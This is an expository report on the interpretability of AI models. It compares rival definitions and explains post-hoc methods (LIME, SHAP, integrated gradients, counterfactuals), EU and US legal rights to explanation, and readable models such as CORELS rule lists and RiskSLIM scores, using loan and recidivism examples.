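# Interpretability and explainability of AI models, and why fixing their failures is hard

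## What interpretability and explainability mean

Interpretability and explainability are overlapping names for the effort to understand why AI models produce the outputs they do. The effort is necessary because engineers write a procedure that learns from examples, and that procedure then sets millions or billions of numbers that no person chose. As Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

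Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the wish for explanations to the expert systems of the 1980s, which drew conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists. Interest in explanations returned when banks, courts and hospitals began to rely on models trained from data, and the US defense research agency DARPA funded a program on explainable AI, which it abbreviated as XAI.

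The words "interpretability" and "explainability" cover several different requests, as a refused loan shows. When a bank's model scores an application below the cutoff, the applicant wants a reason, preferably one that helps her next time. In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor to disclose the "principal reasons" for a refusal and to describe accurately the factors it actually considered. An auditor wants the full calculation, from the figures on the form to the score. An engineer at the bank has learned that the model lowers people's scores for something it should ignore, and wants to correct that error without changing the other decisions.

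### From a formula to a transformer

For some models, one look at the arithmetic serves all three people. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noted that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a number, its weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a lender looks only at years of credit history, $y$, and late payments, $m$:

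$$z = -1 + 0.5y - 0.8m, \qquad \text{probability of repayment} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The lender approves a loan when the probability reaches one half. An applicant with one year of history and two late payments gets $z = -2.1$, a probability of about 11 percent, and is refused. The late payments took 1.6 off her score, more than anything else, so they are the natural reason to give her. But even with no late payments, she would have had $z = -0.5$, a probability of about 38 percent, and still been refused. The auditor can check every step by hand. An engineer who decides that 0.8 per late payment is too harsh can change it to 0.4 and work out in advance how that affects every applicant.

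Neural networks lack this convenience. A neuron, a single unit of the network, computes a weighted sum much like the one above and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. Weights stay fixed after training, but activations are computed anew for each input. So a researcher can observe an activation only while the model is processing an input, and an engineer who changes a weight changes it for every later input.

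The lender could also give the whole application, as text, to a large language model. Nearly all such models are transformers, which stack many layers with the same structure. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then does two things to these vectors.

Attention moves information from one token to another. For each token, the layer computes three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the query as what information the token needs, the key as what it offers, and the value as the information itself. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more of the other's value the layer adds to the first token's vector. In the phrase "two late payments", this can add to the vector at "payments"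 the information that there were two and that they were late. The feed-forward part of the layer then processes each token separately, expanding its vector, applying the nonlinear function neuron by neuron, and shrinking the result back to the original size. According to Barolo, these feed-forward parts contain about two-thirds of a model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has 126 layers.

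Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its own contribution, and the running sum is the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream at one token after layer $\ell$. When the last layer has made its addition, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. At the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel. It does no computing of its own, and whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The channel is also crowded. A single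 feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model the neurons below outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. Anyone hoping to find "late payments" in a slot of its own has little reason for confidence.

A language model learns by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while LoRA, a method that uses fewer resources, trains small added matrices instead. Neither stage rewards the model for keeping information where a person could find it. Finding the reason, following the calculation and making the repair become separate research problems, although one glance at the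 two-input formula was enough for all three.

### Rival definitions

Researchers have never agreed on which of these problems "interpretability" and "explainability" each refer to. In 2016, Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable even though interpretability "has no formal technical meaning", and proposed dividing the term into two categories.

One half is transparency, which concerns how the model works. The strictest form is simulatability, which means that a person can work through the entire calculation from the input and the weights in reasonable time. A weaker form, decomposability, requires only that each input, weight and operation have an intuitive meaning. Lipton also included transparency of the training procedure, for instance a proof that it will always reach the same solution. The little loan formula does well on all of these, but Lipton denied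 that any family of models is inherently transparent. A linear model with very many inputs, or an unwieldy list of rules, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a weight that looks meaningful may depend on which other inputs the model includes. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has data on old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

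The other half is post-hoc explanation, which gives users further information about a model without necessarily revealing its mechanism. Examples include written justifications, pictures that highlight parts of the input, and lists of similar past cases. Lipton pointed out that people explain their own decisions this way, since their explanations are unlikely to describe how their brains work. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that anyone who claims interpretability should settle on a definition and show that the model meets it. It also warns that a post-hoc account tuned to please its audience may be both plausible and misleading. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes the same division as one between how a model functions and how it behaves. Lipton thought the division useful but "not absolute", a reservation that later writers have mostly supported.

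*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes interpretable models from explanations. The builders of an interpretable model constrain its form so that people can use and follow it, although what counts as interpretable differs by field. An explanation is a second model that imitates most of the behavior of an opaque one. Rudin gives a lending example, in which the explanation is that the black box predicts a higher risk of default on a new loan for people who are delinquent on current credit. Lipton had treated post-hoc explanation as one form of interpretability. Rudin considers it an inferior substitute for interpretability and argues against relying on it in serious decisions.

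Broniatowski's report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as IR 8367, uses the two terms nearly the other way round. There, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, and an interpretation gives the output's meaning for someone who has to make a decision. In one example, a rental applicant is rejected. The explanation lists the coefficients of a logistic regression and shows that the applicant's figures produce a result below the threshold; it need not single out any factor. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and should build one up. Another example is a car's check-engine light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.

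Broniatowski bases this choice of words on experimental psychology, mainly fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people take in both the exact details of a thing and its rough gist, and prefer to decide on the gist. A developer hunting for a bug needs the details, whereas a loan applicant can usually do more with the gist. That seems right whatever the two are called. Regulation B requires some of each, because it calls for "principal reasons", which are a gist, and for a description of the factors actually considered, which is about the mechanism.

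The NIST vocabulary, however, is a poor guide to how specialists talk. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on language software, most of them in industry and the rest at universities. Ten tied explainability to a model's outputs and decisions, and ten tied interpretability to its internals, which is the opposite of Broniatowski's assignment. Seven of the 15 said the words were interchangeable, so at least two of the ten who linked explainability to outputs must also have said this. The sample is far too small to represent the profession (the researchers had approached 94 people), but it suggests that some specialists are inconsistent in their own use of the terms, in addition to disagreeing with one another.

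*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability in terms of a model's structure and explainability in terms of its scientific content. In its scheme, a model is interpretable if one can read off, or at least approximate, how its outputs depend on its inputs and parameters. It is explainable if one can connect what it has learned with existing knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant, because the equation's form stays the same. In the loan formula, seeing that each late payment subtracts 0.8 would be interpretation, and linking that figure to what economists know about why borrowers default would be explanation.

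On this view, models that are explainable but not interpretable generally do not exist, because one has to identify some component or behavior of a model before relating it to anything. Rudin's "explainable" machine learning, an unreadable model with an explanation attached, looks like a counterexample. The physicists answer that partial interpretation is enough, and that probing an opaque model from outside already provides some. They also apply "post-hoc" to both interpretation and explanation, meaning only that the analysis begins after the model is finished.

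Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing explanation methods, sorts the earlier literature into three camps. The first holds that a model with a transparent mechanism can explain its outputs by default. The second holds that an explainable model is interpretable by default, but that an interpretable model may still fail to yield a valid explanation. The third, which Zhong finds mainly in surveys and applied work, uses the two words interchangeably. Zhong describes the first camp as making interpretability a "prerequisite" for explainability, but the argument reported is that interpretability is sufficient for it. The second camp and the physicists are the ones who treat it as a prerequisite. Zhong chose the literature for its variety and disclaims any conclusion about how common each view is.

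*Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) gives a wider sample of the disagreement by listing definitions from 13 works. Miller treats interpretability and explainability as synonyms. Molnar calls explainability the stronger term because it requires both interpretability and additional context. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as an ability to explain, so their definition of one term relies on the other. For Berente and colleagues, interpretability depends on the reader, so a model may be interpretable to one person and not to another. Their view is closer to Broniatowski's than to that of most computer scientists.

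The newer term "mechanistic interpretability" has a firmer definition. Barez and colleagues limit it to work that engages with a model's internals and makes causal claims about them. Researchers establish such claims by switching off a component or replacing its activation and checking whether the output changes. Feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output, does not qualify on its own, because it identifies which words of the loan application mattered but not how the model processed them. A small classifier that detects from the activations whether an application mentions a late payment does not qualify either, unless someone shows that the model uses that information.

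The work is older than the label, and Barez and colleagues trace its history. In 1986, Hinton showed that networks can learn representations that span several units, with neurons that encode recognizable properties. In the 1990s, other researchers extracted simple state machines from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus produced images showing that the early layers of a vision network responded to edges and later layers to more complex patterns. In 2020, Olah and colleagues turned such findings into a research program that treated a network as a set of understandable features connected by understandable algorithms. Groups that had worked separately on vision and language gradually came to share the label.

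### Usage from here on

No single way of defining the two words would suit everyone, so the rest of this report uses narrower terms and keeps "interpretability" as a loose name for the whole field. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision produced after the decision, usually without describing the internal computation. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to describe the computation inside a trained network in terms people can understand. (It also begins after training, so it would be post-hoc under the physicists' definition, but here "post-hoc explanation" refers as much to what the account leaves out as to when it is produced.) An inherently interpretable model is one designed so that a person can follow its whole calculation. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and merely plausible if it only sounds right.

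These labels matter less than what people do with a model, because each activity has its own standard of success. The bank's letter to the applicant succeeds if it names factors that really counted against her and lets her act on them or contest them. The auditor's description must meet a harder standard, because it should predict how the score will change when someone alters the parts it describes. The engineer's change is judged only by how the model behaves afterward. It should remove the error, including from applications that word the same facts differently, and keep correct decisions correct.

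Meeting one of these standards is weak evidence of meeting another. For example, "two late payments" may be a truthful reason but give the auditor nothing to trace. Describing a mechanism is also less likely to lead to a repair in a large network than in the loan formula, where understanding the 0.8 meant knowing what to change. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can identify a mechanism in a large network, confirm by intervention that it causes a behavior, and still be unable to control that behavior reliably.

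## The case for explaining decisions from outside the model

When a bank refuses a loan applicant, she cannot change its model, but she can correct an error in her file, dispute the refusal, or change her finances and apply again. To do any of these, she needs to know which facts about her affected the decision, and a map of the model's neurons would not help.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that an explanation should help a person understand why a decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result. They made a legal and technical argument that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. Describing how a complex system reached one decision is also technically hard, and the description may mean little to the person who receives it. Companies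 have reasons to withhold it too, since it could reveal trade secrets, violate other people's privacy or help applicants game the system.

Engineers also have reason to explain decisions from outside the model, because a method that never looks inside works on every model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, called this property "model-agnostic". Their method, LIME, sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs, so it applies equally to a decision tree, a neural network or whatever replaces them. A team can use it to compare candidate models of different types, or to examine a model already in service that nobody designed to be readable. A 2025 review article, *Classifying XAI Methods to Resolve Conceptual Ambiguity*, still lists LIME and its near contemporary SHAP among the most common techniques of this type.

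### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", relies on the idea that a model too complicated for any simple formula to describe may still behave almost linearly close to a single case.

Suppose a classifier has labeled an online post as being about atheism. LIME first represents the post as a list of words, each either present or absent, regardless of how the classifier represents text internally. It then makes thousands of altered copies by deleting random selections of words, runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability that comes back. Copies that resemble the original get more weight. Finally, LIME fits a linear formula to the weighted results, using no more than a set number of words, and the coefficients of that formula are the explanation. A large positive coefficient on a word means that, near this post,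 the word's presence pushes the classifier toward "atheism". Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is a candidate formula, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of $g$ on the altered copies, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness to the case $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. For images, LIME grays out patches of the picture instead of deleting words. In 2016, explaining a prediction from 5,000 altered copies took a laptop under three seconds for a model made of 1,000 decision trees. An explanation for Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

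Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a flawed classifier. They had trained it to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of the held-out test examples correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned the quirks of one collection of messages, so its test accuracy didn't show how well it would do on other text. Finding this out required no knowledge of the classifier's weights. In further experiments, people without expertise in machine learning used LIME to pick the better of two classifiers and to improve a poor one by choosing which words it should ignore.

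### Shapley values: dividing the credit

LIME's user must choose how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and the method doesn't determine the right choice. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's designers had made such choices by rule of thumb. Their alternative, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

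An invented approval score illustrates the Shapley rule. An applicant with neither a high income nor low debt scores 10. High income alone raises the score to 30, low debt alone raises it to 20, and the two together raise it to 80. Income's share of the rise from 10 to 80 depends on whether high income is added before or after low debt, so the rule averages its contribution over both orders.

| Order | Income adds | Low debt adds |
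|---|---|---|
| Income first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 80 − 30 = 50 |
| Low debt first | 80 − 20 = 60 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 40 | 30 |

The shares, 40 and 30, add up to the full rise of 70. For any number of features the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is the set already counted when feature $i$ is added. The term in brackets is what $i$ contributes at that point, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, each fraction is one half.

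The argument for this rule is that it is the only one that meets three reasonable conditions. The shares plus the starting value must equal the model's output. A feature that is missing from the case must get nothing. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination as it did before, its share must not fall. Building on a theorem from 1985, Lundberg and Lee showed that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

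LIME can violate them, as the same example shows. If the applicant's actual case has a weight of 1, the two cases that lack one advantage have a weight of one half each, and the case that lacks both has a weight of one quarter, then the best linear fit assigns about 47 points to income and about 37 to low debt. Before rounding, these sum to about 83, though the score rose by only 70. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model, keeps LIME's regression but changes the weights so that the formula has to match the model exactly when all the advantages are present and when none are. In this example, it assigns 40 points to income and 30 to low debt.

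SHAP needs predictions for applicants with some features missing, but most models cannot score an applicant without, say, her income. SHAP is therefore defined using the average of the model's predictions over the incomes she might have, given everything else known about her. To make the calculation practical, many versions assume that features are independent and take the missing values from other people's records. This may pair one person's income with another's debt in a combination that no real applicant has. The calculation is also slow, since 20 features have about a million subsets, so the software uses only a sample of them.

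Averaging over other people also makes the explanation depend on who they are. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that each share is the feature's weight multiplied by the gap between the applicant's value and the average value. The applicant refused by the lender's formula has one year of credit history and two late payments. When her values are measured from zero, the late payments look like the main reason for the refusal. But if the average applicant has five years of history and one late payment, then relative to that average she loses 2.0 points for her short history (four years at 0.5 each) and only 0.8 for her one extra late payment. Both descriptions of the formula are correct. The theorem determines how to divide a difference once someone has chosen the comparison, but it doesn't determine which comparison belongs in the letter.

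### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a faster method if the user can compute gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. The software that trains networks already calculates gradients, but computing them requires more access to the model than submitting applications and reading the scores.

The gradient at the input makes a poor explanation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ would get no credit, although raising $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the entire output.

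Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, or vectors of zeros in place of the words of a text. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each input has traveled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

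In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient of one half, multiplied by the distance of 2, gives $x$ the correct credit of 1. The credits always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line were usually enough to approximate this difference to within 5 percent, and users can check the sum themselves.

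The approval score above can also be written as $10 + 20h + 10d + 40hd$, where $h$ and $d$ run from 0 to 1 for income and low debt. Along the straight line, $h$ and $d$ rise together, so the average gradient is $20 + 20 = 40$ for income and $10 + 20 = 30$ for debt, the same as the Shapley values. But the two methods can disagree. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, which go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which was smaller throughout, while the Shapley rule gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

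The original argument for integrated gradients was that it alone satisfies certain axioms. Others then found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument with four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods. Shapley values also have a uniqueness theorem, so two methods with axiomatic support can still explain the same function differently. The axioms make each method's assumptions explicit, but someone still has to choose between the methods.

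One of the 2017 axioms sums up the outside view. It requires an attribution method to give the same explanations for any two networks whose outputs match on every possible input, however different the networks are inside. That seems right for the applicant, since both networks would treat her the same in every circumstance. But an auditor who wants to trace the calculation can't use such a method to tell which of the two networks the bank is running.

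Engineers have still used integrated gradients to find faults in a network's design. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical credit even though they were bonded to different neighbors, because the architecture failed to combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. They also found that the name "charles" helped trigger the yes-or-no label in a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need.

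### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the applicant's circumstances that would have changed the decision. It shows her how much would have been enough, which attributions do not. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that it would have offered the loan at £45,000.

They took the form of the statement from philosophical work on knowledge, where one condition for knowing something is that you would not believe it if it were false. In their version, a fact explains a belief if the believer would give it up were the fact different. The explanation can be correct even if the belief is foolish. If somebody trusts a person for being a Capricorn, "you would not trust him if he were a Leo" correctly explains the trust, whether or not astrology is true. Similarly, the loan counterfactual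 describes what the model's decision depends on, not whether a higher income makes anyone a better borrower.

Finding one is like training in reverse, since the algorithm keeps the weights $w$ fixed and adjusts the applicant:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term penalizes an altered applicant $x'$ whose score misses the target $y'$, and $d$ penalizes distance from the real applicant $x$. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to the target. Restarting from random points can produce several answers. Wachter and colleagues consider this useful because some may suit the applicant better than others.

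The advice depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and adding up the results. This tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. Suppose that in the lender's data the typical spread is two years of credit history and one late payment. The applicant with one year and two late payments needs a score of at least zero, and the nearest way to reach it is to have 5.2 years of history, at a distance of $4.2/2 = 2.1$. Having two years and no late payments would be farther away, at $1/2 + 2 = 2.5$. If the typical spread of credit history were only one year, those distances would be 4.2 and 3, and the advice would switch to the second option. The applicant cannot undo a late payment, so Wachter and colleagues recommend considering what a person can change.

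Their own experiment shows how the search can go wrong. They trained a small network on a law school dataset to predict first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. With a crude measure of distance, the search proposed students whose race was a fraction or a negative number, although the data use only 0 (for white) and 1 (for Black). Once they forced race to be 0 or 1, it proposed grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6 for students whose real averages were 2.7 and 3.7. Rescaling the features brought the grades back into a normal range. The same mathematics can produce adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network assign a different label. A counterfactual therefore has to describe someone who could exist and who is similar to the original person.

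### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation of individual decisions. It applies when an organization bases a decision on output from one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". As Leaseurope, a trade federation for the leasing industry, points out, the annex includes systems that assess creditworthiness, though it exempts those that detect fraud.

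It is less clear when the right begins. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act, citing delays in technical standards and national preparations. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. On its wording, the right has applied since 2 August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that the right covers no systems until then. An applicant could reply that legislators postponed other provisions by name and would have named this one too if they had meant to delay it.

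The amended Article 111 also favors the lender. If a high-risk system is already in service when the postponed chapter begins to apply, the Act binds the system's operators only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Read literally, the article could leave an older credit model outside Article 86 for years.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contained no binding right to explanation. But in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a mobile phone customer who had failed an automated credit check. It held that the GDPR lets people demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that an organization actually applied to their data. The court said that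 handing over a complicated formula would not meet this duty, but that telling people how different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does, might.

In the US, the duty to explain a refusal of credit is older and more specific. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons, which they do in an adverse-action notice. Under the regulation's official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason. For scoring systems, the commentary allows the lender to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for people who only just passed. The comparison with all applicants is the same calculation as SHAP for a linear model, and it would put credit history at the top of our applicant's letter.

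Neither Article 86 nor Regulation B requires a description of the model's mechanism, but Regulation B does require the stated reasons to be true. A lender that uses SHAP to choose the reasons for an opaque model's decision relies on SHAP to identify the factors that actually counted, and the uniqueness theorem cannot guarantee that SHAP does so.

### How much the defenders claim

Wachter and colleagues want organizations to offer counterfactuals for every automated decision, favorable or not, even when the law doesn't require it. They don't make a similar demand for access to the model, although they call public understanding of how algorithms work an important goal. They argue that people can have usable reasons for decisions before that goal is met.

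Wachter and colleagues also caution that a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends. In the law school experiment, the search changed Black students' race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The search left white students' race unchanged, but that does not show that race had no effect on their predictions. To detect systematic bias, the researchers prefer statistics on large numbers of decisions to explanations of single ones.

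They also doubt that local approximations such as LIME, another outside method, suit the general public. Such a model has to trade off accuracy, simplicity and the range of cases it covers, and they found that local models could give widely differing estimates of a variable's importance even when there was only one variable. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that LIME is faithful near the case in question, and they concede that it can fail even there if the model being explained is sharply nonlinear. LIME can also miss features that its explanations have no way to express. For example, a list of important patches won't reveal that a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint. Ribeiro and colleagues propose estimating how well the simple formula fits and showing the user that figure along with the explanation.

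Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses, a limit that applies to attribution in general. In the approval score example, income alone adds 20 points, low debt alone adds 10, and the other 40 appear only when an applicant has both. Shares of 40 for income and 30 for low debt divide the credit fairly, but they do not show this interaction. Someone who read them as a forecast would expect low debt alone to add 30 points rather than 10.

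## The case for models that are readable by construction

Nobody who could see the approval formula itself would make that mistake, because one of its four terms is the 40 points for having both advantages. Rudin argues that organizations making high-stakes decisions should use models people can read this way, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterward.

An explanation that reproduced everything a black box computes would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it matches the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and a rejected applicant can't tell whether her case is one of them.

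An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can approximate a score that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race directly, but outsiders cannot check because its formula is a trade secret.

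This argument works best against explanations that imitate the model, as LIME's do. It does not work against a counterfactual such as "you would have qualified with $5,000 less debt", which can be true without reproducing the model. A lender can confirm it by running the altered application through the model. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change to the application may not be the easiest one for the applicant to make, and the lender doesn't know whether the applicant would find it harder to pay off debt or to get a better-paid job.

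### A list of three rules

COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff enter 1 percent of them wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of scores rest on at least one mistake. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether a far shorter model could predict as well. (Rudin was one of the colleagues.) They took ProPublica's records of 6,907 people whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, and predicted who would be charged with a new crime within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this list:

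1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offenses, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

These rules are the whole model. Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the people for testing. Seven runs gave these rules, and three added another for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offenses. On average the lists were right 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS. Eight other learning algorithms, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, did not differ significantly from CORELS in accuracy either. None of them predicts well. Because 46 percent of the people were charged again, always predicting "no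 new charge" would be right 54 percent of the time.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

$$R = \text{fraction of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.005$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least half a percent of the training cases. Checking every possible list of up to ten rules would take about 21 million years. CORELS instead builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest $R$ that any list with the same beginning could reach. If that value is no lower than the $R$ of the best complete list so far, it discards every list that begins that way. On the Florida data, the search took about 36 seconds on a laptop and proved that no other list built from the same candidate conditions has a lower $R$ on the training data.

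A readable model can still treat groups unequally. When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use race, none of its rule lists did. Yet both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly flagged Black people more often than white people, and wrongly cleared white people more often. For CORELS, this may be because its rules use age and past crimes, and Black people in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6 for white people. Because the rules are readable, a court could debate whether age should count at all, which is hard to do with a secret formula.

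### Points and curves

A scoring system gives a graded answer by adding up whole-number points. Rudin reproduces one, found by an algorithm called RiskSLIM, that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for a longer arrest record, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. A person loses a point for being 40 or older.

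| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a predicted risk of 73.1 percent. The table is a logistic regression with whole-number weights, and each percentage comes from the same formula as the lender's, with $z$ equal to the score minus 1. Good whole-number weights are hard to find because rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to lose accuracy. RiskSLIM instead searches directly among whole numbers from −10 to 10 and adds a penalty for each factor it uses.

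Generalized additive models also add up contributions, but they replace each fixed weight with a curve:

$$z = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

The lender's formula subtracts 0.8 for every late payment. An additive model might subtract 1.2 for the first and almost nothing for the fifth, and anyone could see this by plotting the model's curve for late payments. A sum of separate curves cannot reproduce the 40 points that the approval score adds only when income is high and debt is low. Some additive models therefore include extra terms for chosen pairs of inputs.

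In 2018 FICO ran a contest that required entrants to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain how it worked. Rudin's team entered a readable additive model instead and won one of the prizes. According to Rudin, readable and opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data.

### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin's explanation for these ties is the Rashomon set, named after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It contains all the models that fit the data almost as well as the best one:

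$$\{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models being considered, $L$ measures error, $f^*$ is the best model in the family, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy the user will tolerate. Rudin argues that when this set is large, it often contains at least one model that people can read.

In the Florida data, noise enlarges the set. Each test of CORELS used about 690 people. For a model that is right two-thirds of the time, chance differences in who is in the test group typically shift the measured accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. One such test can hardly distinguish a model that is right 66 percent of the time from one that is right 67 percent of the time. According to Rudin's slides for ECML PKDD (2025), a machine learning conference, noisier outcomes also make a model's results on its training data a worse guide to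 its results on new data. Much of what a complicated model learns in such cases is accidental, so a simple model loses little by ignoring it.

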